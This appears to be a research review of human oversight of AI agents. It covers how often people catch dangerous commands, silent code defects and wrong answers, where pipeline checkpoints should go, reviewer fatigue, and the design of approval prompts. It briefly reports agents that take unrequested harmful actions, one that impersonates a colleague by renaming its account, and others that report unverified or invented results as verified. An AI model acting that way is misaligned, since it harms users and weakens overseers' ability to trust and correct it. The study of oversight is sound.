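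Some evidence suggests that people approve harmful actions in real projects too. Anthropic used a language model to re-grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This figure isn't the share of harmful actions that users failed to catch, because nobody counted the ones they refused, and some of the actions may have run under permissions users had granted earlier.

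Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results can be used to estimate the average catch rate but not to compare individual testers. Perhaps about one tester in seven reads every prompt and would catch nearly every dangerous command, or perhaps every tester catches about one in seven. Choosing the right reviewers could solve the problem only in the first case. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would show which explanation is right, although testers might become suspicious after the first.

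Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Repeated approval probably does make people less careful, but this experiment can't show by how much. Anthropic doesn't report randomly assigning testers to see the command early or late, and people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50. The drop is also much steeper than in Cymek's letter-searching experiment, where people working alone found only about a tenth fewer targets by the end.

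Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its announcement doesn't include the commands or how often testers refused safe ones. An outside team could remove much of the doubt by repeating the experiment with developers working on their own code. Even if the true catch rate were three times the measured rate, people would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

### Why approval rates aren't catch rates

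Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. In an earlier post, it gave the figure as 93%. These rates don't show that users approve prompts without reading them, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve almost all of them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. A user who rejects 30 in 1,000 may or may not have rejected the dangerous one.

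When Claude presents a plan, by contrast, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan describes the work in ordinary language, usually before much of it has happened, and the user knows what they wanted. But users can also reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another approach, and the 39% leaves out the bad plans they accepted. Researchers would need to know which plans were faulty to calculate how often users catch bad plans and how often they reject sound ones.

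Many users skip approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns them off, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A catch rate measured on prompts doesn't cover commands that ran without one. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and users caught 13.6% of them in the other three-quarters, they would catch about 10% overall.

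In the interviews and survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. This is reasonable as long as people can tell which tasks are risky, but it fails when a dangerous command appears in a task that feels routine, as in Anthropic's experiment.

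### A higher catch rate for everyday actions

People did much better in a smaller study with no connection to Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied 18 actions by an AI assistant during a simulated day. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

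Not every approval of an unrequested action was a mistake. Most participants (88%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. But preference doesn't explain every approval. Another group in the study set rules in advance and then decided some cases as they arose. These participants approved the action in 24 of the 56 cases where they had said beforehand that the assistant should never take it.

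Signal detection theory allows a rough comparison between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants had a catch rate of 59.6% and a false alarm rate of 5.9%, so their discrimination (d′) was 1.8 and their threshold (c) was 0.7. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for its testers. If they refused about 3% of safe commands, the rate at which real users refuse prompts of any kind, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. On that assumption, they were worse than Yan's participants at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and less willing to object.

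The testers could have had a low d′ even if they were able to recognise a dangerous command, because clicking without reading lowers d′ just as ignorance does. The theory assumes that a reviewer forms an impression of every item, but someone who clicks without reading forms none. Training people to recognise dangerous commands would do little to stop them clicking without reading.

How rare the unwanted actions were could explain much of the difference between the studies. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary prompts. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and the session ended after 18 decisions. These factors all differed at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Yan's participants also had no real money or privacy at stake, so neither study shows what people do when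 a mistake would harm them.

### Code that passes its tests

Reviewers of finished work can examine the whole result, run it and ask questions about it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 programmers do this. Each programmer completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

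In a billing task, for example, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect. It was 75% for the billing error but only 8% for an error that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. A different set of six defects would have produced a quite different overall rate.

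Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where the checking failed.

| How far the participant got | Number of the 71 tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. Almost everyone did some extra checking, but they often reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. Once participants had evidence that exposed the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. They mostly failed earlier, because they hadn't thought of a test that would have exposed it. A team that records whether its reviewers ran tests would have counted nearly all of these 71 reviews as diligent.

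Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. A person's thoroughness rating may therefore be useful when compared with their own usual ratings, but not with a colleague's.

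Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time went to fixing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that participants who missed a defect would have caught it with five more minutes. The share of defects resolved also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

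Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether people become more alert after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. They suggest that renewed attention may fade after a single success. But the 11 tasks came from six people, and one catch in 11 is compatible with a true rate of 40%.

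The 9% catch rate is also suspiciously low. Participants caught about 40% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure in that round of tasks, so if their alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40%. Chance or differences between the participants probably explain at least part of the result.

A clearer improvement came between the two rounds of the study. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in their first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Their checks became more relevant, though not more frequent, and they interpreted the results better. One participant described suspecting a trap after failing a task that had seemed to go well. Some of the gain may have come from practice rather than feedback. Reviewers at work also rarely learn so soon which errors they missed.

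### Answers from an agent that browses the web

Silent errors also get past people when the finished work isn't code. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, with 12 people in each. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was supervising. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

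In the last study, participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. The published averages imply that people using the agent's ordinary record of its steps caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 24 correct ones. A redesigned display produced the same number of catches. With the ordinary record, people took about 4.5 minutes when they caught an error and 4.2 minutes when they missed one. They only had to judge the answer, not fix it, which supports the view that repairs account for some of the time difference in Dissanayake's study. (They also had a target of five minutes per task, which would have narrowed any gap.)

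When participants in these studies accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic, for example, would not reveal an invented ticket price.

### A company that doubled its output

A company's records may give a better picture of ordinary work than these small studies of short tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company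 labelled about 90% of all changes as AI-authored.

The share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly over the same period. It would probably have risen if reviewers had started letting many more bad changes through. Reviewers also scrutinized AI-written code. After adjusting for size, AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month.

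But people were reviewing a smaller part of the code.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes also tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. By these figures, the number of changes with a written comment from a person still rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. A steady revert rate therefore can't show that human review remained as effective. The AI reviewers may have caught errors that people no longer caught, or the AI-written code may have contained fewer errors.

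Reverts are also a poor measure of errors. Developers have to notice a defect before they can revert the change that caused it, and a silent defect may go unnoticed for months. When they do find one, they often write a fix instead of undoing the whole change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold at this company while changes of all kinds rose 1.8-fold, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found no surge of fixes in the two weeks after AI-labelled changes merged, but they could match fixes only to a repository, not to the file that had changed. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly but that they can't rule out slower damage, and the data support no stronger conclusion.

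Open-source projects show a similar decline in review. In AI research and development projects on GitHub, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found about half as many review comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, before coding agents were common. People also reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean fewer errors caught if the code has improved, and neither dataset records how many errors there were to find.

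Human review sometimes stops serious harm. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a human maintainer who refused a harmful change that an AI agent proposed.

### Commands, plans and finished work

The four experiments with known errors give very different catch rates.

| What people reviewed | How common errors were | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
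| Coding commands (Anthropic) | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Everyday actions (Yan) | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Finished code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks, visible failures in 2 more | 39% | Not reported |
| Finished answers (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Half | 54% | 8% |

The lowest catch rate, for approving single actions, comes from the only experiment in which errors were rare, so the prevalence effect may account for much of it. The catch rates for finished work would probably be lower too if nearly all of that work were correct, as a good agent's would be. These results therefore don't establish that people are worst at approving single actions.

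There are stronger reasons to doubt that a long series of approval prompts catches errors. Each added prompt lowers the share of prompts that contain an error, unless it covers a risky action. Reviewing actions one at a time can also miss some harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with cases where an action looks acceptable alone but completes something the user would have forbidden, so a user who reads every prompt carefully could still approve each step. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice is consistent with its experiment if such prompts are few enough for people to read.

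Plans avoid much of the repetition, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with them. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood request, because the user knows best what they meant. But it can't reveal errors that arise later. A sensible plan for the aquarium task would say "find the ticket prices", and the error appeared only when the agent couldn't find a price. Approving a plan might also make people less careful afterwards. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted a wrong answer because the steps the agent took from its plan seemed logical. To find out whether this is common, researchers could plant faults in some plans and in the execution of others, and vary whether people approve the plan first.

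Finished work contains more of the evidence, but reviewers have to decide what to test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) documented the habit of trusting code because it passes its tests. Reviewers who do this would miss every silent defect in Dissanayake's study, since all of them passed the automatic check. The programmers who did best chose a requirement, worked out what the code should do in an awkward case, and tried it. This is a small independent check, because the reviewer knows the right answer before seeing the code's output.

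## Where do errors enter a pipeline, and where should checkpoints go?

When a person reviews an agent's finished work, the mistake that spoiled it may have happened dozens of steps earlier. An earlier checkpoint would have left less to repair, but the reviewer might have had less evidence that anything was wrong. A team that can't review everything needs to know when errors usually enter and when they become noticeable.

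### Early errors and late symptoms

Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Failure as a Process*, 2026) traced 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that work through the command line. In each run they marked the decisive error (the point after which the agent never recovered) and the first visible sign of trouble. Claude drafted these labels, and two people then read each run in full and decided the final labels.

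The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically appeared around step 16.

In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without an error message. The agent acted as if the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. No error message appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to a repository that wasn't there. A person who reviewed the run at step 10 would have seen orderly progress, but checking the agent's current folder at step 3 would have revealed the error at once.

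In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. In the 88 runs where they could measure it, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure came a median of 67% of the run later. A language model did all the annotation, and nobody has checked a sample by hand. However, other researchers had already labelled the decisive mistake in these runs themselves, and the model's answer was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. When the two differed by more, the model usually placed the origin earlier, often in a plan that already contained the wrong assumption.

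Studying only failed runs makes early errors look more harmful than they are. Zhao and colleagues found that agents made and corrected at least one error in 71% of successful runs. A reviewer who stopped work at every early error would often fix something the agent would have corrected itself. Agents responded to warning signs before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. A checkpoint is therefore most useful where no warning will appear, as in the repository example.

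A hard task could cause both an early error and a failure, so tracing alone doesn't show how much damage one wrong step does. Gurram (2026) measured this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* by running the same tasks with and without a planted error. After the agent wrote its first request to a tool, such as a weather service, software swapped one detail for a plausible wrong one (Manchester for London, for example). Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the planted error raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5).

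In the 376 pairs where the altered request ran without technical errors, wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This larger effect is less certain because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened after the swap. The agents rarely recovered. Of the 286 answers that turned from right to wrong, 157 came from runs in which the agent never repeated the request with the correct detail. The models were old and the tools were simulated, so the effect may be a different size in current agents, but a single wrong input can clearly be enough to make the final answer wrong.

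Most of this damage could not be seen in the final answer. Gurram also had three language models judge the answers against a short description of each task, without the correct tool results. They found that errors rose by only 2.5 points on the same pairs. People given the same material did no better. A majority of three annotators accepted eight answers in which the agent had run no tool and had only described a plausible result.

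Pipelines are especially vulnerable to early errors. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted faults in the messages between agents. Agents arranged in a sequence completed only about 3% of their tasks, while agents in a flat network, where correct information could arrive by another route, completed 53%.

### When a reviewer could see the error

At an early checkpoint, the record may not yet contain evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. A reviewer who stopped the run when the error entered could have found evidence contradicting it in 32 of them, or about a third. A reviewer who read the whole record just before the failure could have found such evidence in 68, or nearly three-quarters.

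This seems to conflict with Singh and Pawar's experiment, where planted errors were harder to detect at the last stage of a pipeline than at the first. But their checker saw only the text each stage produced, while the full record of a run keeps the original evidence and accumulates more. A reviewer at a late stage needs that record as well as the finished output.

The agents mostly ignored contradicting evidence in their inputs. In 41 of the 68 runs, an agent received such evidence and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on regardless. One agent, whose job was to verify the distances to some gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

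Wang and colleagues also had the language model assess which safeguards could have observed and reached each error. It judged that human review could have reached 31 of the 95 errors (33%), and it never chose human review as the most direct safeguard. It judged that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have reached 70 (74%). A person could presumably read the same evidence, so the gap probably comes more from how the annotation protocol defined human review than from what people can do. None of the runs involved a person, and nobody has rerun them with the safeguards in place.

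Reviewers also need to know exactly what the agent was supposed to do. Zhao and colleagues gave another language model the opening part of a run and asked whether the run was already past recovery. The model recognised 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored an explicit requirement, the share recognised rose from 3% to 22%. A human reviewer who joins a run halfway through with only a vague idea of the task would probably face the same problem.

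This monitor flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no recovery, so a team that waited for a flag before bringing in a person would nearly always act too late. Newer models may do better, but for now there is a case for scheduling some checkpoints in advance.

### How long a check can wait

In 39% of the failed coding runs, the run became unrecoverable on the same step as the decisive error, and the median gap was one step. This is less than the difference between steps 7 and 12 because a minority of runs had long gaps. Only a fifth of the runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps, so a checkpoint every ten steps would be guaranteed to come in time only for those. Most of the production agents in the survey described earlier took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In runs like the failed coding runs, that person would often arrive after the decisive error but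 before any sign of it.

However, "past recovery" describes only what the agent did. Someone who found the website in the wrong folder at step 20 could still tell the agent to move it.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show why quick recovery matters. In the model, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error into a clean run, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently at each later step. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing a run that contains an error, about 60% survive. Under the same assumptions but with no other repairs, 77% of runs are still recoverable at a checkpoint 5 steps after an error, 60% at 10 steps, and 36% at 20 steps. These percentages are illustrative, and the 5% chance of permanent failure matters most.

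That chance is low in a pipeline that only reads sources and writes its own files. The LUMEN system completes an evidence review for less than $30 in model fees, so a team can afford to run it again, though people will have to repeat their checks. The reviewer also has to correct the cause of the error. Wang and colleagues report that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

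Delaying a check does more harm when an agent changes something outside the pipeline. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent. Requiring approval only for changes to shared systems would have interrupted a person twice, compared with 98 times if every action had needed approval.

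### What radiotherapy's checks could catch, and what they caught

Hospitals have long faced this problem in radiotherapy. Staff scan the patient, outline the tumour, plan the dose, check the plan and set up the machine, and a mistake in an early step can pass through all the later ones. In *Common Error Pathways in CyberKnife™ Radiation Therapy*, Mullins, Mazur and colleagues (2020) mapped the process for one robotic treatment system at an American hospital and found 155 steps, 88 of which were safety barriers.

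Staff reported 221 incidents between 2012 and 2019. Most began early, around the first consultation and the planning scan. The process had 88 barriers, and 48% of the incidents still reached the patient in some form, but more than half of the incidents concerned scheduling, billing or insurance. Staff found 29 of the 30 problems with treatment plans before treatment. No single barrier caught most of the incidents. The most effective one, a physicist's check before treatment, caught 14. In one of those, someone had calculated 30 gray as a single dose when it was meant to be spread over five sessions.

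In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues judged which of 15 common checks could have detected incidents that staff at two academic clinics reported between 2007 and 2010. From 4,407 reports, they selected the 292 with the greatest potential for harm and 30 milder ones. A physicist's review of the plan could have detected 63%, and every other check less than half.

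Seven checks combined could have detected 97%, and adding more brought no improvement. Some common checks, including a standard test of complex plans before treatment, added little. A check that performs well alone may only catch errors that another already catches, so a team choosing its next checkpoint should ask which errors its existing ones miss.

The 97% is the share of errors that Ford and colleagues judged the checks could have detected, and they already knew what each error was when they made that judgment. A physicist reviewing a stack of plans doesn't know whether any of them contain an error, so the 97% is not a catch rate.

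In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined 356 potentially serious events at one institution that had begun before the physicist's review. They judged that the review had caught or could have caught 180 of them (51%). Of those 180, 125 went through the review, and the physicist caught 47 (38%). If the 125 were typical of the 180, the review would catch about 19% of the potentially serious errors that arise before it (38% of 51%).

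Incident reports are an imperfect basis for these rates. They leave out errors that nobody noticed, which makes the review look better than it is, and errors that a physicist fixed without filing a report, which makes it look worse. Researchers have since planted errors in radiotherapy plans to avoid this problem.

On average, four of the 15 checks could have detected each high-severity incident that Ford and colleagues examined. If four checks each caught 38% of the errors they could detect, and their misses were independent, together they would catch 85% of those errors. If their misses were highly dependent, they would catch 67%, by the nuclear handbook's formula. Several mediocre checks can still be valuable, but even 85% is well short of 97%.

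An American radiotherapy department also moved a check earlier. According to Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, its weekly meeting to review new cases rarely changed anyone's care because treatment had already begun. In 2012 the department replaced the weekly meeting with a daily one before planning starts, where physicians, physicists and planners go over each prescription and tumour outline. They changed something in 28% of cases.

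The table shows how often the main check for a given type of error caught it, based on reports from 2019 to 2021.

| Check, in order | Type of error | Reported errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Daily meeting before planning | Wrong target dose | 61 of 83 (73%) |
| Daily meeting before planning | Dose in the plan differs from the intended dose | 34 of 44 (77%) |
| Physicist's review of the plan | Plan not as good as it could be | 7 of 22 (32%) |
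| Final plan check | Wrong settings for the radiation beams | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Final plan check | Wrong side of the body | 14 of 16 (88%) |

The table can't show whether the early meeting did well because it came early, since several people took part and they were looking for different errors. The kind of error evidently matters a great deal, as the same final check caught 88% of wrong-side errors but 31% of wrong beam settings. The 28% figure suggests another advantage of early review. The common errors haven't been filtered out yet, so reviewers find something to correct often enough to keep looking.

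### Final, midpoint or stage-by-stage review

*Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, presented by Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues at a health-economics conference in November 2026, compared different placements of human review in an AI-assisted pipeline. The pipeline prepares evidence for health technology assessment, which health systems use to decide which treatments to pay for. Experts examined 100 intermediate outputs from ten cancer-treatment scenarios and judged 40 of them wrong. Of these errors, 24 remained with a final review, 14 with a midpoint review, and none with a review at every important stage.

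The researchers decided in advance at which checkpoint a reviewer could reasonably identify each type of error, then calculated how many errors each arrangement would leave. No reviewer had to find the errors. The stage-by-stage arrangement scored perfectly because the researchers had assumed that each type would be caught at one of its checkpoints. Like the 97% in radiotherapy, the result measures how many errors would be visible at a checkpoint.

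It is still useful if we add a catch rate. Reviewers could see 16 of the 40 errors at the end, 26 at the midpoint, and all 40 if they checked every stage. The table applies two catch rates from elsewhere, the 60% in the opening example and the 38% that Gopan and colleagues measured. In these calculations, reviewers have one chance to catch each error.

| Review | Errors left if reviewers catch everything visible | If they catch 60% | If they catch 38% |
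|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Final only | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| Midpoint only | 14 | 24 | 30 |
| Every important stage | 0 | 16 | 25 |

The order stays the same, but the differences shrink. With a 38% catch rate, moving the review from the end to the midpoint removes only about four more errors. The table also assumes that people review as well at many checkpoints as at one. Reviewers checking every stage would have to catch more than 39% of visible errors to leave fewer errors than a single midpoint check that catches 60%.

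The benefit of earlier review also depends on how serious the errors are. Dhaundiyal and colleagues rated 14 of the errors as material, meaning that they could affect the conclusions. Under their assumptions, final review would catch 13 of these but only 3 of the 26 lesser errors. If so, a team that cares only about material errors would gain little by reviewing earlier. But the assumption about material errors is doubtful, because an inverted odds ratio is material and can look ordinary in a finished report. All the researchers work for Evalueserve, a research and analytics company. They call for a prospective study that would also measure the experts' time.

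### When more checkpoints make reviewers worse

Each added checkpoint takes some of the attention reviewers need for the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for approval prompts. An automatic guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a person. Turan tested the guard on 125 actions, after labelling 83 of them as needing approval or a block.

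The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until a set number of actions, called the capacity, and then gets steadily worse:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (actions reviewed − capacity), but never below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25, for example, catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Sending this reviewer a harmless action can therefore make them less likely to catch the next dangerous one.

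| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to the reviewer is less safe than letting the guard approve about a third of them. Turan says this result follows from the assumed reviewer fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. A reviewer who made no mistakes across all 125 actions should see all of them.

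The real rate of fatigue is uncertain, since Anthropic's testers seemed to tire far faster than Cymek's participants. If reviewers tire as slowly as Cymek's participants did, the best share would be close to 100%. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break, and a team could raise its capacity by dividing the work among more people.

The best share in the table wouldn't suit most coding sessions, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. Nearly every action in ordinary work is safe, so a reasonable guard could let far more of them run if it were good at distinguishing safe actions from dangerous ones. On this deliberately difficult test set, the guard could avoid approving anything dangerous only by sending nearly every safe action to the reviewer too.

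How well a system identifies its doubtful output can matter more than its accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's to reach 76% reliability, presumably because the second system was better at identifying what needed review.

Reviewers can also do harm by interrupting. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a partner who could answer questions, comment on drafts and authorise actions. GPT-4.1 played the partner, so the tests don't measure how real people behave or tire. Even so, averaged over five models, the share of tasks solved was 8.4 percentage points higher with a partner than without one.

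Wu and colleagues then tested a more active partner, which volunteered information at a fixed point in the run, on 145 coding and research tasks. With this partner, the agent solved 27 tasks it had previously failed but failed 13 it had previously solved. Coding tasks accounted for 19 of the gains and 6 of the losses. Research tasks accounted for the other 8 gains and 7 losses, a net gain of only one. The researchers attribute the losses to input that came too early, repeated what the agent knew or distracted it. Because the agent attempted each task only once per condition, some of the gains and losses may be due to chance.

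The best kind of involvement depended on what the agent lacked. When the user had requirements the agent didn't know about, the agent succeeded on 29% of the tasks it had failed alone if it could ask questions, and on 17% if its partner could comment on drafts. When the work needed repeated checking, the figures were 14% for questions and 31% for comments. When actions needed permission, an explicit approval step prevented unauthorised actions in every case, while questions or comments alone did so in about half.

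These percentages come from small groups of tasks, but the pattern makes sense because a person can supply a missing requirement before work starts but can correct a faulty draft only once it exists. In five of the six kinds of problem Wu and colleagues tested, the best single form of human involvement did better than all three together, although some of the gaps were small.

### Dividing an hour of review

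Suppose that a team running the evidence review has one hour on Friday afternoon, and the pipeline has five outputs waiting. Unless someone objects, it will act on all of them over the weekend. The value of reviewing each output is roughly:

harm prevented = chance of an error × stakes × share of the harm that lasts × chance that the error is visible × chance that the reviewer notices it

The stakes are the harm an error would do if nobody ever corrected it. The share that lasts is the part of that harm that would remain even if someone found the error later, so it measures reversibility. To keep the example short, suppose each output is equally likely to contain an error. The score in the table multiplies the three factors that differ between outputs, using invented numbers.

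| Output | Stakes | Share of harm that lasts | Chance the error is visible | Score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratios for a guideline panel, with the trial reports | 100 | 50% | 80% | 40 | 30 |
| Changes to the team's shared database | 60 | 80% | 50% | 24 | 20 |
| Emails asking trial authors for missing data | 20 | 100% | 90% | 18 | 10 |
| List of excluded studies, titles only | 60 | 50% | 20% | 6 | 0 |
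| Draft charts | 10 | 10% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

How many minutes each output should get depends on how quickly extra review time becomes less useful. Suppose the first ten minutes on an output catch 40% of its visible errors, the next ten catch another 20%, and each further ten minutes catch half as many as the ten before. The team can then give each ten-minute block to whichever output gains most from it. The first block goes to the odds ratios, where it gains 16 points (40% of 40). The second goes to the database, where it gains 9.6, and the third goes back to the odds ratios for another 8 (20% of 40).

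The whole hour of review prevents 49.6 points of harm by this measure. Giving every output 12 minutes would prevent about 39, a fifth less, because 24 minutes would go to the charts and the list of studies, where review prevents little harm.

The scores are guesses, so a team should try other values before relying on them. If errors are twice as likely in one output, for instance, its score doubles. But even with rough scores, a team can see when something other than more review time would help. If the team could restore its database from a backup, the share of harm that lasts might fall from 80% to 10%. The database's score would then drop from 24 to 3, and the team could spend the database's 20 minutes of review on other outputs.

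The list of excluded studies gets no review time, even though a wrongly excluded trial could change the result, because a reviewer can rarely tell from a title that a study belongs in the review. Suppose that showing the abstracts raised the chance of spotting such an error from 20% to 80% without slowing the reviewer down. The list's score would rise from 6 to 24, and the best division of the same hour would prevent 55.2 points of harm instead of 49.6.

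## What should a reviewer be shown and asked to do?

In the last example, adding abstracts to a list of excluded studies made an hour of review more useful. A team designing a checkpoint decides what evidence the reviewer sees and what they must do before work continues. Researchers have tested several of these choices, and some popular ones did little good.

### Evidence from earlier steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four approval prompts. In one example, a user tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent is allowed to send files, so the request looks fine. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file to the invoice rows and the rows to the original instruction.

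The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media. Each used one of the four prompts for 12 decisions, and in half of these the action broke the user's instructions. The plainest prompt briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but put the instruction at the top and stated the combined effect just above the buttons: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The participant had to decide whether the instruction allowed this.

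| Prompt | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging them by consequence may have helped further. With that arrangement, people approved forbidden actions 7.9 percentage points less often than with the log, after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each prompt, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance.

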